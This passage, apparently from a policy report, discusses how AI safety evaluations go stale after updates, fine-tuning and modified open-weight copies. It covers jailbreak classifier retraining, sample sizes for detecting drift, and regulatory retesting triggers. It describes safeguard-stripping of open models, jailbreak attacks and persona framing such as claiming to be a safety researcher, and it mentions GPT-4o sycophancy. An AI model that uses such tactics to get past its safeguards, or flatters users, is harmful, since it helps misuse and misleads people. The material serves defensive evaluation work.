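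Better records are technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, gives each deployed version an identifier calculated from its contents. A tester who records the identifier can later confirm that the files have not changed. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent elsewhere. One person did all their scoring, although a second checked the evidence. They could examine only public information, so companies may keep much better records internally.

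Independent testing could fill some of the gap, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict or could discourage benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for tests that researchers run in good faith and in the public interest.

Customers can also test updates themselves. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest that a company using someone else's model write down how the model is allowed to behave, test each kind of risk separately and block any update that fails a test. In their exploratory trials, targeted tests revealed declines that overall scores had hidden. However, a customer can block an update only if the provider still offers the old version, and cannot test an unannounced update beforehand.

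### Fine-tuning and modified copies

Customers often fine-tune a model for their own work, which can accidentally weaken its safeguards. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data eroded a model's safety training. An insurer that fine-tuned a model on its own customer letters might therefore end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests, and the original developer's test results would not reveal the change.

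Training a model on fewer than 100 examples can be enough to undo unlearning, as Bengio and colleagues note in their November 2025 update. They also describe models that were fine-tuned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Testing a modified model only on the subject of its new training would miss such effects.

In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit organisation, published a test that included open-weight models whose refusal training had been removed. It tested 162 models with 627 requests that a person planning an attack might make, and ranked 134 of the models, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. The score measures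 how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on severe subjects.

The National reports that 81 of the 134 models gave a complete answer, 51 gave useful advice and two passed provisionally. LBC identifies those two as Anthropic's. All 13 modified copies failed. The original Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, scored 97, and its modified copy about 3. ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026) gives an average response rate of 87–92% for the modified copies on the terrorism questions.

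The fall from 97 to 3 is strong evidence that a test of an open-weight model's refusals is almost no guide to how altered copies of it will respond. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the benchmark measures whether a model supplies what the user asked for, not whether anyone could carry out what the answer describes. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models.

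Hugging Face, the largest public collection of downloadable models, objected to some of the recommendations. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that removing refusals does not necessarily make a model harmful, because refusals can also block useful work. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, leading closed models refused to help investigate, so its staff used Chinese open-weight models instead. This is a good argument against treating every modified model as a weapon, but it does not show that the original model's safety score applies to the modified copy.

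CBS News reports that altered versions of popular open-weight models appear online less than three days after release. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test how hard a model's safeguards are to remove before they release it. This test would be more informative than another score for how often the model refuses harmful requests, because the developer cannot recall copies of the model once it is released.

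The test also shows that the failure rate can depend heavily on users even when the model stays the same. Standard models gave usable answers to 1.9% of requests from someone who claimed to be a terrorist and 16.9% from someone who claimed to be a safety researcher. Malicious users could therefore raise the failure rate almost ninefold just by changing how they describe themselves.

### Retraining classifiers against new jailbreaks

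A developer that finds a new jailbreak can often retrain a classifier much faster than the main model. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on six kinds of jailbreak and three language models. Their most successful method had four steps:

1. The developer finds at least one successful example of a new jailbreak.
2. A language model writes about 1,000 similar attempts aimed at different harmful requests.
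3. The developer trains the input classifier on the real and generated attempts, together with harmless requests.
4. The developer adjusts the blocking threshold to keep the overall refusal rate about the same.

Retraining the classifier on one example of each kind of attack reduced the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for variants it had not been trained on. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time, and a variant that had worked half the time about 3.2%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, though the researchers caution that this may be partly because they used requests from WildChat for both training and testing.

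The laboratory experiment used models from 2024 and earlier. The researchers chose the variants, so no attacker searched the retrained classifier for a new weakness. The results show that a developer can fix a known weakness quickly, but they provide less evidence about how long it takes someone to find the next one.

Some attacks also take more retraining than others. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that needed two updates to reach its best performance against some attacks built from standard templates, while attacks that encoded or translated the request were harder. A classifier can lose old abilities as it learns new ones, so it is important to retest it on the original kinds of prompt. This classifier's median F1 score on those prompts was still 85% after the updates.

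Sangfor uses this approach in production. Ming and colleagues describe a system that monitors live traffic for new kinds of jailbreak and for harmful subjects the classifier does not cover. When the system confirms one, it starts a round of retraining that produces a new version of the classifier. Ming and colleagues followed the classifier through six rounds. The company therefore has current evidence about what its classifier misses, but only for failures the system can detect.

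The speed of retraining matters less when detection is slow. Suppose attackers use a new jailbreak 100 times a day, the developer needs ten days to notice it, and retraining takes another day. The attackers would use it about 1,100 times before the fix. Cutting retraining to an hour would prevent about 96 of those uses, while noticing the jailbreak after two days would prevent 800.

Each new version also needs its own tests, which should cover the surrounding software, where an error can let attacks through. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on generated attacks may fit a classifier too closely to a few test cases. They recommend regular red-teaming by people.

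Running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic would show what retraining changed. Suppose each flags 500 of a million exchanges, and 400 of these are flagged by both. The flag rate is the same, but the classifiers disagree about 200 exchanges. Reviewers could read those 200 to see whether the new version makes better decisions, although they would still miss any attack that both versions let through.

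### How many prompts a comparison needs

Serious failures are rare, so a developer needs many prompts to detect a change in how often they happen. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, and the developer wants to know whether an update has raised the rate to 0.2%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The approximate number of prompts for each version is

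*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the old and new failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, *n* is about 23,500. The developer would expect about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one.

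| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.115% | about 750,000 |

In the example, a test with 1,000 prompts would be far too small. Even if the true failure rate had doubled to 0.2%, the new version would have about a 14% chance of producing no failures.

The last row matters for products that change often. Five updates that each raised the failure rate by 15% would together double it, but a developer would need about 750,000 prompts per version to detect the first. Each update could pass a comparison with the version just before it, so developers should also compare each update with the last version they tested thoroughly.

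Testing for many problems at once makes false alarms more likely. A developer that tracked 20 independent kinds of failure at the 5% significance level would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing had changed. Using a stricter level of 0.25% for each kind would keep the overall chance near 5%, but would raise the number of prompts in the example to about 45,000 per version for each kind of failure.

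Giving both versions the same prompts can reveal changes that an average hides. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple drift statistic:

*D* = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

An outcome might be answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. Suppose a model newly answers 60 of 10,000 requests after an update and newly refuses another 60. The refusal rate stays the same, but *D*, the share of requests whose outcome changed, is 1.2%. A reviewer needs to read only those 120 cases to see how the outcomes changed. *D* does not count a change from a safe answer to a dangerous one, since both are answers. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content of answers separately and adding fresh prompts to the fixed set.

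A model's answers can also vary without any update. If it refuses a borderline request half the time, two runs of the same version will differ on that request half the time. The developer should run the old version twice to learn how much difference to expect. A developer who finds no change should also report the largest change the test could have missed, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends.

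A trend in test results means little if the test has changed. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in an earlier release. MLCommons warns against reading the drop as a safety improvement, because the two releases used different models, prompts, attacks and graders. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot has a similar problem as a baseline for the October test. The Combating Terrorism Center describes nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, only about 90 per model.

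### Rules on when to test again

Existing rules mostly require a new assessment after an important change, but they largely let developers decide which changes are important. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies should update their risk reports when a material change undermines the earlier assessment, and generally every six months for their most capable models. California's transparency act, SB 53, requires a new public report when a company releases a substantially modified frontier model. Neither sets a minimum number of prompts or hours of red-teaming for a new test.

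Abraham and Bucknall criticise rules that use terms like "material change" for rarely tying them to measurable behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold based on computation, which mainly concerns fine-tuning. Computation is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can affect safety with very little computation, and a new system prompt can do so with no training at all.

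How much developers re-evaluate a system also depends on the size of the release. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study described substantial re-evaluation for major releases. The GPT-4o update shows the weakness of that approach, which is that a developer can misjudge how much an update will change. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterwards that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

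The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan describing the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what risks the changes might create. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Other significant changes still need a new review.

A plan of this kind would suit the routine retraining of a classifier. The developer could agree in advance that each new version must block a fixed set of old attacks, stay below a stated flag rate and withstand a set number of hours of red-teaming. Such a plan would suit a new general-purpose model less well, because nobody can list all its new abilities beforehand and because people use a chatbot for almost anything, while a medical device has a defined use.

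Abraham and Bucknall propose different requirements for three kinds of change. A large change in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in general behaviour would require new documentation. A change to a component such as a classifier, tool or system prompt would require disclosure within a fixed time. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and they acknowledge that companies could learn to do well on the test prompts while behaviour changed elsewhere.

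These triggers might have been too weak to catch the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. A model can become more sycophantic while still refusing weapons requests as often as before and gaining no new dangerous abilities. Unless the fixed tests measured sycophancy, the update might have required only new documentation.

### Expiry dates, triggers and monitoring

An expiry date on test results is easy to enforce, and it works even when the developer doesn't know anything has changed. It is most useful for red-teaming results, because attackers keep learning even when a system stays the same. On its own, though, it prompts retesting too rarely for a product that changes often. With weekly updates and a six-month limit, a developer could release about 26 versions between tests.

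Triggers can require a test for each of those updates, and small changes would need only small tests. But triggers depend on somebody recording the changes honestly, and a new jailbreak online will not lead to a test unless the rules count it as a trigger. A limit on cumulative change would help with many small updates. For example, the rules could require a full test once *D* between the current version and the last fully tested one exceeds 1%.

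Continuous monitoring can detect problems that nobody thought to test for, as it did with GPT-4o, but only after users have encountered them. It is also slow for rare subjects in small products. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages. At that rate, collecting 23,500 relevant messages would take 47 million messages. A very large service could collect them quickly, but a product with 100,000 messages a day would need more than 15 months.

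The three methods work best together because each misses problems that another can catch. Developers could run a fixed set of tests on every update and, where they have the data, replay recent conversations. A large cumulative change, a serious incident or a new kind of jailbreak could trigger a full retest, much as a system returns to an earlier level on Lavin and colleagues' readiness scale. Red-teaming results could also expire after six months, even without an update. Small companies would need to rely more on shared tests and their model provider's results, so accurate version names would be especially important to them.

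Retesting helps only if the developer can act on a bad result. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day because it controlled the product and still had the old version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch, so the developer needs much stronger evidence before release.
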